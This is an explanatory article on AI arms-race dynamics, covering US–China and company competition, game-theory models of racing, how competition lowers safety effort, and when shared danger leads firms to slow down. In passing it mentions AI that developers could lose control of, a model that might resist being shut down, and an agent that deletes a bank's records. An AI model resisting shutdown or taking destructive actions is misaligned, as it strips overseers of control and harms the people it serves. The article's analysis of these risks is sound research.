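# AI arms-race dynamics and the case for global safety frameworks

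## What counts as an AI race

An AI race is a competition in which developers or states gain from reaching more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals. Most of the concern is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A competitor in a hurry may cut its safety effort, meaning the time, money and computing power it spends, and the delay it accepts, to make AI less likely to cause harm. A state that fears falling behind may do something drastic to catch up. Proposals for international rules on AI rest largely on the idea that rivals who would like to be more careful would lose too much if they did so alone. How far that is true depends on the kind of competition, and officials, journalists and researchers use "AI race" and "AI arms race" for several kinds.

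### Who competes, and for what

In late 2026 the leading developers were the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The best systems from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were months behind. Leads of this size tend not to last. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), gives the example of o1, the first OpenAI model built to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released it in September 2024 and disclosed little about how it worked. Competitors learned from the release alone that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same type.

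The US and Chinese governments have both declared their ambitions in AI. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the Race" and aims for global dominance. China's State Council announced in 2017 that the country meant to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and American technology and defense circles noticed the plan at once, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, concludes that no other country can realistically secure independent access to every layer of the technology.

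The companies compete for market share. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the Bennett School at the University of Cambridge, describes this competition as close to a zero-sum game, in which one company's gain is another's loss. Governments hope for economic growth, influence over technical standards and military strength. The largest claimed benefit is the decisive military advantage that some advocates of racing expect for the first owner of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that, for this to happen, military capability would have to jump so fast that rivals could neither catch up nor interfere, and the new system would have to destroy their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

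The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could make a disarming strike feasible. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he points out that nobody could rehearse such a strike under real conditions and that the defender has cheap countermeasures such as decoys. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that governments will act on what they believe they would gain by winning the race, whether or not they are right.

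### Four competitions with one name

*AGI*, a set of slides by Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental tasks), counted national strategies, competition for research talent, business applications and military uses among the "races" in AI. Discussions of safety need to distinguish four meanings of the term.

Strictly speaking, an arms race is a competition between states in which each builds up military power in response to the other. The war in Ukraine is an example. Arbel and Tokson note that both armies deploy drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission, a kind of weapon governments have long negotiated over at the United Nations. It is safe to infer that each side builds its drones in response to the other's, since the two countries are at war. Neither Russia nor Ukraine leads in frontier AI,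 so an arms race in AI weapons can happen separately from the contest to build the most capable general systems.

When most American politicians speak of the race with China, they mean a contest between states for general AI leadership, but the word "race" fits this contest less well than their speeches suggest. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that secrecy and controls on technology have not so far reached the level of the nuclear arms race. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and allowed Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions. The two countries may also have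 different goals. According to Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, the United States measures leadership by computing scale and the performance of frontier models, while China looks to how deeply AI enters public services and industry. China's 2017 plan and its developers' speed are good evidence that it is competing for leadership, but weak evidence that it is racing to superintelligence. Chinese leaders' private intentions are less clear, and Rendall and colleagues cite press reports from late 2025 that talk of superintelligence had begun in China too.

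The commercial race between companies is the easiest to document. Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. OpenAI clearly benefited from being first, but it is unclear how long such a benefit lasts, because customers switch between models on price and convenience. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the race between companies is the only race to general AI that really exists. In a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he calls the stronger versions of the US–China story a fiction. He argues that a race needs two competitors who are both trying to win, and that the actual race is among companies based mostly in the United States.

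A race to the bottom is a process in which each competitor lowers its standards because the others do or may. It can happen within any of the other three competitions or outside them. Part of the cause is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who acts. A company that releases a risky system early collects the revenue but bears only a share of the harm if something goes wrong. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) points to a long line of research showing that externalities and competition each push people toward greater risks. Together, they can set off a rush to deploy.

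Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, observes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that, as of September 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each reserved the right in their safety policies to relax their safeguards if others did so. This meets half of the definition of a race, because the policies explicitly tie each company's standards to its rivals' conduct. But reserving the right to lower standards doesn't mean that a company has lowered them.

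### The security dilemma

States can slide into an arms race that none of them wants. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic account of how this happens. Without a common government, the steps that make one state safer tend to make others less safe. Suppose the United States trains a model to find and repair weaknesses in its own networks. The same skill would find weaknesses in China's. Chinese planners cannot tell which use the Americans intend, so they prepare for the worse one and train their own model. American planners, equally unsure of China's intentions, then see the Chinese model as a threat.

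Jervis identified the dilemma as milder when defense has the advantage over attack, and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet with AI. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Brundage, contrasts AI with nuclear forces. Outsiders can count missiles, but progress in AI is contained in datasets, private code and computing clusters, most of it controlled by commercial developers with their own timetables. Opinion is divided on whether AI favors attack or defense. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI will help attackers, for instance to design biological weapons or locate submarines, but also doubts that it could ever make a first strike safe.

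Kreps concludes, unusually, that if uncertainty about the other side is what makes rivals dangerous, then the long, unclear period before general AI arrives is the worst time, and moving through it quickly could be safer than lingering. She openly assumes that governments and companies can observe one another's test results and the scale of their training runs. But a race tends to remove that visibility. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to promote secrecy, and a fast race in secret would leave rivals as uncertain about each other as before.

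### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In one simple game-theory model of a race, each side would hold back if it knew that the other would. In another, it would race anyway. In both models, two states, A and B, choose at the same time whether to hold back or race. The tables show what each outcome is worth to them, with A's payoff first. Only the order and rough spacing of the numbers matter.

Prisoner's dilemma:

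| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing gives A more in either case, and B faces the same payoffs. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 10 if both held back. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own choice.

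Stag hunt:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt is named after a story about two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Katzke and Futerman use these payoffs and call the game a "trust dilemma". It differs from the prisoner's dilemma above only in that racing alone is worth 2 instead of 12. A now does better to hold back if B holds back, but still does better to race if B races. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects of the other.

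In the stag hunt, if A believes that B will hold back with probability *p*, the expected payoff to A is 10*p* for holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, for racing. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* exceeds one ninth, about 11 percent. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the threshold would rise to one half. Katzke and Futerman argue more generally that the required confidence falls as the gap between the good and the bad equilibrium widens, so far from perfect inspection of an agreement could still be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoff is 10*p* for holding back and 1 + 11*p* for racing, so racing is better even if A is certain that B will hold back. Holding back can be the better choice only if the payoffs change, for example through a penalty of more than 2 for racing alone.

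Diplomats would therefore have different jobs in the two games. In a stag hunt, they need to assure each state that the others will cooperate, through visible conduct, inspections and channels for checking rumors. In a prisoner's dilemma, they need enforcement strong enough to outweigh the temptation to cheat. Katzke and Futerman concede that no realistic commitment between states could outweigh that temptation once a state believes its survival is at stake.

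The case for seeing the AI race as a stag hunt starts from the racers' own premise that superintelligence would overpower every rival military. If that is true, a state close to building it invites attack, losing control of it would be fatal to the state that built it, and whoever controls it at home could overthrow the government. Given these dangers, a state would be better off if nobody built superintelligence than if it won the race. The argument does not depend on shared danger being enough by itself to prevent a race. In one example used to support it, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China builds it if they do not. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, so they build it. But their decision depends on what they expect their rival to do, as it would in a stag hunt, and evidence that lowered the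 20 percent estimate below 10 would reverse it.

The weak point is the value assigned to winning alone. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care above all about survival. But a government that wants dominance for its own sake, as the AI Action Plan's wording suggests, may value winning alone more than mutual restraint, and so may one whose leaders regard loss of control as science fiction. Kreps sees "a genuine prisoner's dilemma" in the narrower matter of openness, because a state that reveals its progress while its rival conceals its own ends up worse off. Facts about the technology don't settle which payoff table applies, because the payoffs depend partly on what decision-makers want and believe. For that reason, people also dispute the words in which decision-makers think about AI.

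### The dispute over the metaphor

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were early to treat the race narrative as a danger separate from any actual race. They argued that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or raise the risk of conflict, and looked for ways to describe AI development that would favor collaboration. Arbel and Tokson have since argued that race talk "manufactures" a security dilemma and so might create the race it describes. When one government announces a race and invests accordingly, the other sees aggressive intent and invests in turn, and each round of spending is then taken as proof that the race was real all along.

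Politicians also use the race metaphor in domestic debates about regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) introduces the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for officials' and AI firms' use of national security language against regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in 2025, argued that America should beat China by innovating faster, without European-style rules for its developers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whom Arbel and Tokson quote, went further and called moving too slowly a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (alignment is the match between an AI system's goals and those of the people in charge of it). These examples don't prove that the metaphor caused the policies, since politicians who dislike regulation would have found other arguments.

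Another objection is that the term misdescribes the technology, since a technology like electricity had no winner. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes AI as "more like the combustion engine or electricity than a weapon" and predicted many AI arms races rather than a single military one. Arbel and Tokson add that a race needs a finish line, as the Moon landing was for the space race, whereas AI knowledge spreads so easily that a leader's advances often speed up its pursuers. They admit exceptions such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, which gave their owners leads that lasted decades because the factories and know-how behind them are hard to copy.

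Arbel and Tokson's claim that there is no finish line depends on their forecast about self-improving AI. Such a system could turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. They may be right, but they also grant that the strategic advantages of superintelligence could be enormous. oiip disagrees with them in the case of the two leading powers, for whom it considers AI "genuinely first-past-the-post".

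Defenders of race talk reply that the incentives exist whatever anyone calls them. A company that falls behind loses customers, and a government has reason to fear a rival's new weapon. Several critics of the metaphor accept much of this. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the rhetoric also reflected real shifts in strategy, Turbov considers it naive to deny that states compete, and Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having.

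Whether describing AI competition as a race makes racing more likely depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, the description has little or no effect, because each side races whatever it expects the other to do. In a stag hunt, each side's best choice depends on what it expects of the other. When President Donald Trump announces that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", he gives Beijing a reason to think Washington is less likely to hold back. If enough such statements push Beijing's estimate of that likelihood below the level at which restraint is worthwhile, China's best choice is to race.

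## How a race lowers safety effort

In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, each side either races or holds back. A developer that races must also decide how much effort to put into safety. The best-known model of that decision is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that a journal published in 2016.

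### A race between two teams

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which stands for its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losing teams' precautions don't affect this probability, because those teams never finish their AIs.

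A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) write in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards a rival's victory as 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

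Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the trailing team has two options. It can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it. Or it can undercut the leader. To do that, it must make up the gap by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety has to be slightly below *s* − Δ, and winning is then worth slightly less than *s* − Δ. Undercutting pays if

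*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

If the leader is more careful than Δ/*e*, it therefore loses the race. It has no reason to be less careful, since extra safety raises the value of a race it is winning anyway. In equilibrium its safety is Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1, which is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also work out the trailing team's safety, which is 1 − *e* times the leader's. With a gap of 0.2, the results are:

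| Enmity | Leader's safety | Trailing team's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0% |

At any enmity below 0.2, the leader is also completely safe.

In the middle row, the race is worth 0.5 to the leader and 0.3 to the trailing team. If both took full precautions, the leader would still win, and the race would be worth twice as much to each team (1 and 0.6). But the trailing team could then win by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which would raise its payoff from 0.6 to nearly 0.8. The leader expects this and cuts its own safety first. The result is a 50% chance of disaster, although neither team wants one or misjudges the danger.

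### Rivals, enmity and information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. The higher μ is, the more the race depends on ability and the less a team gains by skipping precautions. With μ and enmity both at 1 and all capabilities public, their formula gives a 67 percent chance of disaster for two teams and 83 percent for five, because the best two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability. Halving the enmity cuts the risk for two teams to 42 percent.

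Adding teams does not always increase the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and if μ is high, a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. But in every version of the model, lower enmity means lower risk. Bova and colleagues use this result to support a "windfall clause", a promise by developers to donate much of any extremely large profit from AI. A developer that would have to give away most of the prize loses less when a rival wins it. Suppose that enmity is 1, and that developers pledge 90 percent of the windfall to causes and regard that use of the money as only 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then falls to about 0.16, and the leader in the example above, with its gap of 0.2, becomes completely safe. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with that much money and power might not keep its promise.

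The model's most surprising result concerns information. These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give for two teams in two situations:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the risk is lowest when teams don't know any team's capabilities, including their own. A team in that position can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race or only endanger a victory it would have had anyway. When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take more risks with safety. When they know everyone's, the danger comes from close races, in which the leader has to cut safety to stay ahead. Which kind of knowledge is worse depends on μ and enmity, as the second row shows.

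This counts against Kreps's argument, made about the United States and China, that rivals become safer when they can watch each other's progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the problem is more limited when luck is added to the model. Instead of guaranteeing a win, as in the original model, a higher score improves the odds by an amount they call the decisiveness of the race. For one set of values they simulate, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. At that level, a team whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 77 percent of the time. If luck matters more than that, the leader has less to gain by cutting corners, and openness is safer because teams that are far behind find out and stop gambling.

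Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By the time American officials learned the truth in 1961, the United States had built 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union four. Secrecy had intensified that race. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, by contrast, publicly proved a narrow Soviet lead and sped up a race that President Eisenhower had been content to run slowly. The cases show how beliefs about a rival change a government's urgency, but they are weaker evidence about safety, since building up missiles is not the same as skipping tests.

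Developers of frontier AI can test each other's released models, and their leads are short, so their race is closer to the public case than to the secret one. By this reasoning, the danger depends on how much a short lead is worth. A developer has little reason to take large risks for a lead of a few weeks if customers switch freely, but it has a strong reason if its managers believe that whoever builds the first superintelligence wins outright.

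### Why firms race toward something they expect to be bad

The teams in Armstrong's model always expect to gain from success, since the worst outcome is worth 0 and any other is worth more. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for the firm that reaches it.

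To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that safe success is worth 10 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and the winner has a 20 percent chance of causing one. Winning is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12, so every firm would prefer that nobody won. But if a rival wins, a firm expects −20, which is worse than winning because the firm bears the same risk with no chance at the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result about when to deploy. The catastrophe appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out of the decision, however large it is.

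This may explain why some executives warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while building as fast as they can. In an account of the work by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists teach, Dziuda says that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Each firm would be better off under a rule that slowed everyone, so a firm can sincerely ask for such a rule while refusing to slow down alone.

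The critical number of firms also matters for policy on computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings the goal closer. In a market with few firms, it can also lower the risk, because the firms spend part of the extra resources on safety. Above the critical number, it raises the risk. A cap on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a market of two or three firms and lower it in a crowded one. Nobody has shown whether the number of frontier developers in 2026 is above or below the critical number.

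*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model of three laboratories to separate the danger that comes from competing for a prize from the danger that arises because each laboratory bears only part of the harm. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. In the starting scenario, they devote half, move from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top human experts in 18 months, and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule that would be best for the three laboratories together, this transition takes 69 months and the risk is 6 percent. The risk is 12 percent if they still choose separately but speed no longer helps them win the prize. It is 33 percent if speed does help but each laboratory counts all the harm its own research may do.

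Neither force alone produces a figure close to 75 percent. They multiply each other, because a laboratory that counts only a third of the danger it creates gives three times the weight to any advantage from speed. The percentages are not very reliable, since Gan calls the inputs illustrative and sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories race at the speed the scenario assumes. The common rule also cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of computing power, which nearly stops it.

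Competition can also make firms too slow to deploy. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage leads to premature deployment, but that firms may also wait for a rival to discover the problems. Which effect is stronger depends on how much a firm can learn from others' mistakes and how much it loses by waiting.

### When penalties help and when they hinder

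All of these models assume that competitors calculate their best choice. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) instead assume that developers imitate whoever is doing well, and use evolutionary game theory to find out which behavior spreads. A race consists of many rounds. Safe developers spend resources on precautions in each round and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers skip the precautions and move at a higher speed *s* (a different quantity from Armstrong's safety level), but they have a probability *p* of losing all their gains in a disaster.

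In a short race, the final prize outweighs the revenue earned along the way. If everyone is unsafe, the prize arrives *s* times as fast but survives only with probability 1 − *p*. Developers as a group therefore do better by being safe if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Safe conduct needs a higher risk than this before it spreads. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one and half of it from another unsafe one, whereas a safe developer gets half from its own kind and nothing from an unsafe rival. Adding up these payoffs shows that imitation favors safety only if

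*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

For developers who gain 50 percent in speed by cutting corners, the two risk thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, the danger deters developers without any regulation. Between 33 and 78 percent, developers would be better off if everyone acted safely, but unsafe conduct spreads, and Han and colleagues want regulators to step in. Below 33 percent, they find that enforcing safety does harm because it delays benefits that are worth the risk. With more developers in the race, the middle range grows and the upper one disappears.

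Whether losing revenue deters unsafe development depends on the length of the race. In the model, regulators or customers sometimes catch an unsafe developer, who then earns nothing that round. In a short race, this has no effect on either threshold because a round's revenue is trivial next to the prize, and even losing all later revenue would not change the result. In a long race, developers depend on that revenue, and the chance of being caught leads most of them to act safely. Too much monitoring can then make them more cautious than is good for them. Fines and bad publicity may therefore work well on companies that expect to sell AI products for decades, but may fail with the same companies once they believe the decisive breakthrough is a year away.

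The warning against regulating low risks does not apply to catastrophes. In the basic model, a disaster ruins only the developer that caused it. Han and colleagues also examine disasters that hit the other racers, and the thresholds for short races stay the same, but neither version includes harm to people outside the race. This is why a 30 percent chance of disaster can be a risk worth taking in the model. If a disaster could kill bystanders, safety would be better for society at a far lower level of risk, and regulation would help in a wider range of cases.

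### Leaders and laggards

In Armstrong's model, the trailing team never wins and is dangerous only because the leader fears it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper on races between states, gives the trailing side a real chance of winning. In its model, two states gradually learn about a military technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the most powerful version improves a state's odds of winning, but it also raises the chance of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well.

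In this model, close races are often safer. If the states are bitter enemies and the laggard's cruder technology has a fair chance of working, the laggard deploys it before understanding it. Once it has caught up, it can get the same performance from a version it has had time to study, so the risk falls. If the states are only moderately hostile or the laggard is hopelessly behind, it waits, and the risk rises when it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners. Runners who are level have little reason to cheat and those far behind give up, but someone slightly behind may see a shortcut as the only way to win. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar tendency among people playing a laboratory game.

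A government therefore cannot count on a lead to make its own side safe. In Armstrong's model, a government that widens its lead can be more cautious. Among bitter rivals in the later model, widening the lead may leave the other side just far enough behind to gamble on safety. Stafford and colleagues think that reducing the enmity may work better than having outsiders manage the gap by helping one side or the other, which they do not recommend.

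They also find that safer technology can raise the total risk. In one of their examples, with low enmity, both states avoid the most powerful version as long as each use of it carries more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster. If research lowers that chance below about 17 percent, both deploy it at every stage, and a disaster becomes more likely overall. Economists call this risk compensation. The effect disappears when enmity is so high that the states would have deployed the dangerous version anyway, and any improvement in safety then lowers the total risk.

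Laboratories in Gan's model also compensate, but only partly. When a rule raises the share of computing power each must devote to safety from 5 to 25 percent, they increase capability research from 50 to 75 percent, yet the risk still falls from 75 to 54 percent. The net benefit of extra safety work therefore depends on how much recklessness it encourages, and a rule that requires such work without limiting speed loses some of its benefit.

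### Does safety really cost speed?

In Armstrong's model, each unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount. Later models represent the tradeoff in other ways, and the pessimistic results depend on there being one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) explicitly states that rivals settle below the best level of safety if alignment work slows capability growth.

Training a model to be safer can reduce its general ability, a loss researchers call the safety tax or alignment tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work in which training on human feedback made models worse at translation and reading comprehension. It also covers an experiment in which researchers trained two versions of a reasoning model on different sets of safety examples, and the safer version lost more general ability.

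The tax is real for some methods, but its size varies with the method. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) traces part of the loss to training a model to imitate whole answers that it did not write, which disturbs its general reasoning. Concentrating the training on the few words that determine whether an answer is safe gave a better balance between safety and reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports only a marginal effect on general abilities from adding synthetic data to a model's initial training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews several kinds of study and concludes that they do not justify assuming an unavoidable loss of usefulness.

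In Armstrong's model, the risk of disaster falls when safety slows development less. Suppose each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by *k* units instead of one, so that its score is *c* − *ks*. The same derivation then gives the leader a safety level of Δ/(*ke*). With a gap (Δ) of 0.2 and enmity (*e*) at its maximum, the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 60 percent if *k* is one half, and to zero if *k* is one fifth. Safety methods that slow development less can therefore reduce the risk as much as a larger lead or a friendlier rival, and developers can adopt them without anyone else's agreement.

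If safety brings in customers or makes products work, *k* can even be negative. Every team then chooses full safety out of self-interest, and competition raises standards. Parts of the AI market fit this description. A bank will not buy an AI agent that deletes its records, so a developer that prevents such errors wins sales. Han's long races work in a similar way, because a safe developer gains the revenue of a rival caught behaving unsafely.

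Customers pay for safety that they can notice and that protects them. Suppose a developer spends three months checking whether its new model would resist being shut down. A bank that buys the model sees only a later release, and most of the benefit goes to people who will never be the developer's customers. Competition can therefore make products more reliable while developers neglect precautions against catastrophic risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that a race to the bottom starts when safety becomes a competitive disadvantage. The same company can be past that point for one kind of safety but not for another.

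Some safety work also takes time, regardless of how it affects a model's abilities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a faster race gives researchers less time to study systems at each level of capability, and draws people and computing power away from that study. Training methods with a low safety tax don't solve either problem.

The value of a delay depends on what researchers learn during it. In Gan's model, safety knowledge builds up each month and makes every later system less dangerous. When Gan removes that learning, slowing down only adds months spent with dangerous systems, and the laboratories would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

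## When shared danger makes rivals slow down

A company that lost control of a very powerful AI could ruin itself along with its competitors. In Armstrong's model, this danger isn't enough to restrain a race the way fear of retaliation restrained the nuclear powers. Every team considers a disaster the worst outcome, yet the leader still cuts its precautions. The teams in this model, however, choose only once and cannot respond to what a rival does. Economists and philosophers have since studied competitors who can adjust their speed or stop altogether, and they disagree about whether the risk of a shared disaster restrains such competitors.

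### Two firms and a safety line

In September 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or limiting how fast AI capability advances so that safety work can keep up. The usual objection is that if one company slows down, its rivals will press ahead. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

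Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety, which represents progress in alignment research or how well institutions have prepared, advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, that neither firm controls. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm's capability is at or below the safety level. Once it passes that level, a disaster can strike at any time, with a hazard rate *h* (the chance per unit of time, given that no disaster has happened yet). A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently. Until then, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. Since β is smaller than α, both firms earn more when both advance.

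Suppose the firms are level and exactly on the safety line. They can race, or they can pace by advancing only as fast as safety does. Let safety move at half of top speed (*g* = 0.5), let the firms discount future profits by 0.15 a year, and let profits grow by 0.1 a year (α − β) if both race. The hazard is constant above the line. If both pace, profits grow by 0.05 a year without any danger. For each dollar of yearly profit at the start, pacing is worth

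1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10.

If both race, profits grow by the full 0.1. But the hazard acts as an extra discount, because a firm collects next year's profits only if no disaster has struck by then. Racing is worth

1/(0.15 − 0.1 + *h*) = 1/(0.05 + *h*).

At a hazard of 0.02, or about a 2 percent chance of disaster each year, racing is worth 14.3, more than pacing. At a hazard of 0.10, racing is worth only 6.7, less than pacing. The two are worth the same at a hazard of 0.05.

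These figures compare a world in which both firms race with one in which both pace. They don't show whether one firm would gain by switching alone. Fudenberg and Koh work out whether it would, and find three regions. The last column applies their cutoffs to the example, with α = 0.3 and β = 0.2.

| Hazard rate | Which pattern is an equilibrium | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.05 |
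| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Only pacing | Above 0.15 |

The lower cutoff is the same as the break-even point because a firm can guarantee itself at least what it would earn if both firms raced. A firm that races forever from the safety line sets the frontier by itself, since nobody can go faster, so it faces the same danger as if both raced, whatever its rival does. When the guaranteed payoff exceeds the value of pacing, no agreement to pace can last.

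The upper cutoff comes from the choice facing a firm on the safety line, slightly ahead of a rival that never slows. If the firm paces for a short while, it gives up capability at rate 1 − *g* and so loses profits at rate (1 − *g*)α, but it avoids the hazard *h* for that time. Above the cutoff, avoiding the hazard is worth more than the lost profits, so the firm slows down even though it does not trust its rival at all.

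Between the cutoffs, the firms are in something like a stag hunt. They can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other stops pacing, and the threat is credible because racing is also an equilibrium. But a firm that expects its rival to race will race as well. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's simulations, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. This small loss is enough to keep both firms racing, even though each would prefer that both paced.

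This middle region has a width of (1 − *g*)β, so it grows with the harm each firm's progress does to the other. With α at 0.3 and β at 0.2, a hazard of 0.10 falls inside it, and whether the firms hold back depends on what each expects the other to do. With α at 0.12 and β at 0.02, profits still grow by 0.1 when both race, but the upper cutoff drops to 0.06, so the same hazard rules out racing. Shared danger therefore restrains companies best when they take little business from each other, and frontier developers don't fit that description well.

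Faster safety research helps in this model. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the smaller cutoff from 0.05 to 0.02, because firms that pace can advance faster and so lose less by pacing. In the models of Stafford and of Gan, competitors respond to safer technology by taking more risks. Fudenberg and Koh's firms respond differently because they have a safe path available, and better safety research makes that path more profitable.

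Even so, profit-maximizing firms slow down later than the public would want. A hazard of 0.02 a year means a one-in-three chance of disaster within 20 years. The firms in the example race anyway, because a disaster costs them only their own future profits, which they discount. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to everyone else.

### Late starts and hidden models

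The firms in the example begin on the safety line. Firms already above it have to pause until safety catches up, earning flat profits while the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that two firms level with each other and facing a hazard of 0.10 would accept a pause of up to about 3.2 years. If safety needed longer than that, they would keep racing and never return to the line. Restraint that would have been profitable earlier can thus become unprofitable if the firms wait too long.

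A lead creates another difficulty. In the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader slows down to let it. The leader accepts this because both firms then pace together. This would be hard for a company whose valuation depends on being ahead, and harder for a government that regards its lead as a matter of national security. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but they model firms.

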